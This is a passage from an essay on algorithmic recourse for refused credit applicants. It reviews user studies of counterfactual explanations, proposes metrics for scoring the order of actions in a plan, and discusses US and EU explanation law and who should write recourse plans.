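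Preferences are also a poor guide to results. In three experiments reported in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants made plans themselves. They played career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship, chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and earned a larger bonus the sooner a student could reapply successfully. The algorithm that produced the explanations did not have access to the timetable, so it sometimes pointed to courses that would take three semesters when another selection took only two.

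The first experiment compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which are short lists of the features that counted most in the decision. Both led to similar numbers of successful applications, but participants with reason codes found quicker plans when the timetable conflicted with the advice. A later experiment compared reason codes with a pair of counterfactuals. The pair led to more successful applications, but still to slower plans when there was such a conflict. Participants nevertheless liked reason codes least in every experiment.

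These results are evidence against plans that a lender writes without knowing the applicant's circumstances. Most participants given counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted and paid less attention to speed, and a ready-made list of courses might have strengthened that tendency. But the experiments didn't include a planner that had the timetable, which could have found the two-semester plan itself, so the results don't count against using one.

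Bhattacharya and colleagues tested advice with detailed steps in their study of a chatbot about heart disease. The 34 participants played patients, and 94 per cent of them found out how a sample patient could lower the predicted risk, in about three minutes. Several praised the step-by-step advice. The main study had no group that received only the endpoint, so we can't tell whether the steps made the difference. It compared 20 people who had used chatbots before with 14 who had little or no experience. The experienced group scored about 19 per cent higher on the tasks, and 65 per cent of them used the charts to check the advice, against 29 per cent of the others. So the people who most need help with the steps may also be the least likely to notice a bad step.

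In a closer comparison, *ACTER* (2024) found no benefit from telling people what to do instead. Participants saw explanations of car crashes in a driving simulation. One group learned which earlier action to change and what to replace it with, while the other learned only which action to change. In new examples without explanations, the first group identified the correct action 42.59 per cent of the time and the second 42.22 per cent. However, this tested whether people had learned to diagnose crashes, whereas an applicant with a plan only has to follow it.

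None of these studies followed people while they carried out a plan. Barocas and colleagues had called in 2019 for data on the routes real applicants took from refusal to approval. Without such data, no one can say how many people would finish a plan like Dana's, or whether those who did would be glad they had.

### How to score a sequence

Most tests of recourse methods use validity, distance and the number of changed features. All three depend only on the first and last records, so they don't measure anything in between. Suppose three generators each give Dana the target (54, 6, yes, 6) and the same four actions in different orders.

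| Measure | Study, Save, Change job, Save | Save, Study, Change job, Save | Change job, Study, Save, Save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender accepts the stated endpoint | yes | yes | yes |
| Distance in income and savings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Features changed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Every precondition holds | yes | yes | no |
| Months to approval | 19 | 19 | never |
| Lowest savings on the way | 2 | 3 | – |
| Savings after six months | 2 | 6 | – |

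The first three measures give identical results, even though Dana can't begin the last plan. The other two plans take equally long, but saving first leaves her with a larger reserve and gives her six months to reconsider before she pays for the course.

To tell a good order from a bad one, a test has to carry out the actions one at a time in a model of the applicant's situation. It could then report:

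- **Executability:** the share of plans in which every action is possible when its turn comes.
- **Validity after execution:** the share of plans whose actions really lead to an accepted record, whatever endpoint the generator states.
- **Time and total cost:** counted up to the first approval, with each action's cost taken from the state in which the person performs it.
- **Loss from a poor order:** how much longer the plan takes than the best order of the same actions.
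- **Cost of stopping:** the person's position after each step if they go no further, including the money they have spent.
- **Success under failure:** the chance of approval by a given date when actions can fail, and the length of the worst delays.

The loss from a poor order can be written as

$$L(\pi) = T(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} T(\pi')$$

where $T(\pi)$ is the time until the first approval under plan $\pi$, and the minimum covers all orders of the same actions. For Dana, the best order is "Study, Change job, Save, Save", which gets her approved after 13 months, before she needs the last Save. The first two plans in the table therefore each lose six months. The measure helps only where order matters, so it would have revealed little in FASTAR's tests, where people changed about one feature on average.

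These measures depend on the catalogue being accurate. A plan can score perfectly and still fail because a course costs more than the catalogue says. The final test therefore has to be with people. Upadhyay and colleagues offer a useful model because they recorded whether each application succeeded and how many semesters it took. A study of real applicants could also record how many people gave up, and at which step.

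It should also ask what the process was like, because distance is a poor substitute for that. When advised to go from junior college to university, one participant in the study by Tominaga and colleagues responded "That's it?" The paper calls this change a slight adjustment. It alters only one feature, by a distance of 0.40, but would take most people years. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also reports a mismatch between common measures and people's preferences, which led to an interview study with 43 participants.

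### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the actual, specific reasons when they refuse credit, usually no more than four. The regulation's sample form includes reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". But under the official interpretation, which Barocas and colleagues quote, lenders "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

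This is less than an endpoint, and it may name a different feature. One method in the official interpretation compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people have an average income of 44 and average savings of 8, which gives them 44 points for income and 16 for savings. Dana has 40 points for income and 10 for savings, so she is 4 points behind on income and 6 on savings. The lender would list savings first, although her nearest counterfactual was a higher income. It wouldn't have to tell her how much to save or how to do it.

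European law comes closer to requiring an endpoint. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

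The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a statement like "the lender would have approved you with savings of 10" could well be enough. The court didn't make this form of explanation compulsory. It also didn't require the change to be one the person could make, so a lender could presumably mention a higher age.

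Neither law requires a plan. Both are mainly about explaining a decision the lender has already made, and that is a reasonable limit. A legal duty to write plans would push lenders to collect more information about people's lives, and many would probably give generic advice to protect themselves from complaints.

### Who should write it

A lender that chooses to write plans gains some power over the people it refuses. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual, which has to lead to a loan at a particular interest rate, and the lender can pick the rate that earns it the most. In a plan, the lender could also recommend its own savings account or a course run by a business partner. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, which would require the lender to give advice in the applicant's best interests, as a lawyer must.

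An independent adviser, such as a debt charity, would have less of a conflict of interest and might know more about local courses and employers, but wouldn't know the lender's rule. Lenders are reluctant to reveal their models, and Barocas and colleagues warn that giving people many counterfactuals, or letting them explore freely, could reveal enough to reconstruct one. In Dana's case, "income 50" and "savings 10" both lie exactly on the decision boundary. Anyone who knew that the boundary was straight could use those two points to work out that income + 2 × savings must reach 60. They still wouldn't know about the six months in the job, which is the part of the rule most likely to spoil Dana's plan.

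The lender could instead check plans that other people write. Dana would say what she is able and willing to do, and the adviser would help her put the actions in order and work out the record they would give her. The lender would say only whether it would approve that record today. It would refuse (54, 2, yes, 0) and approve (54, 5, yes, 6), so Dana would learn that she has to save before she applies. She would find this out before paying for the course, and without telling the lender why she can't get a raise.
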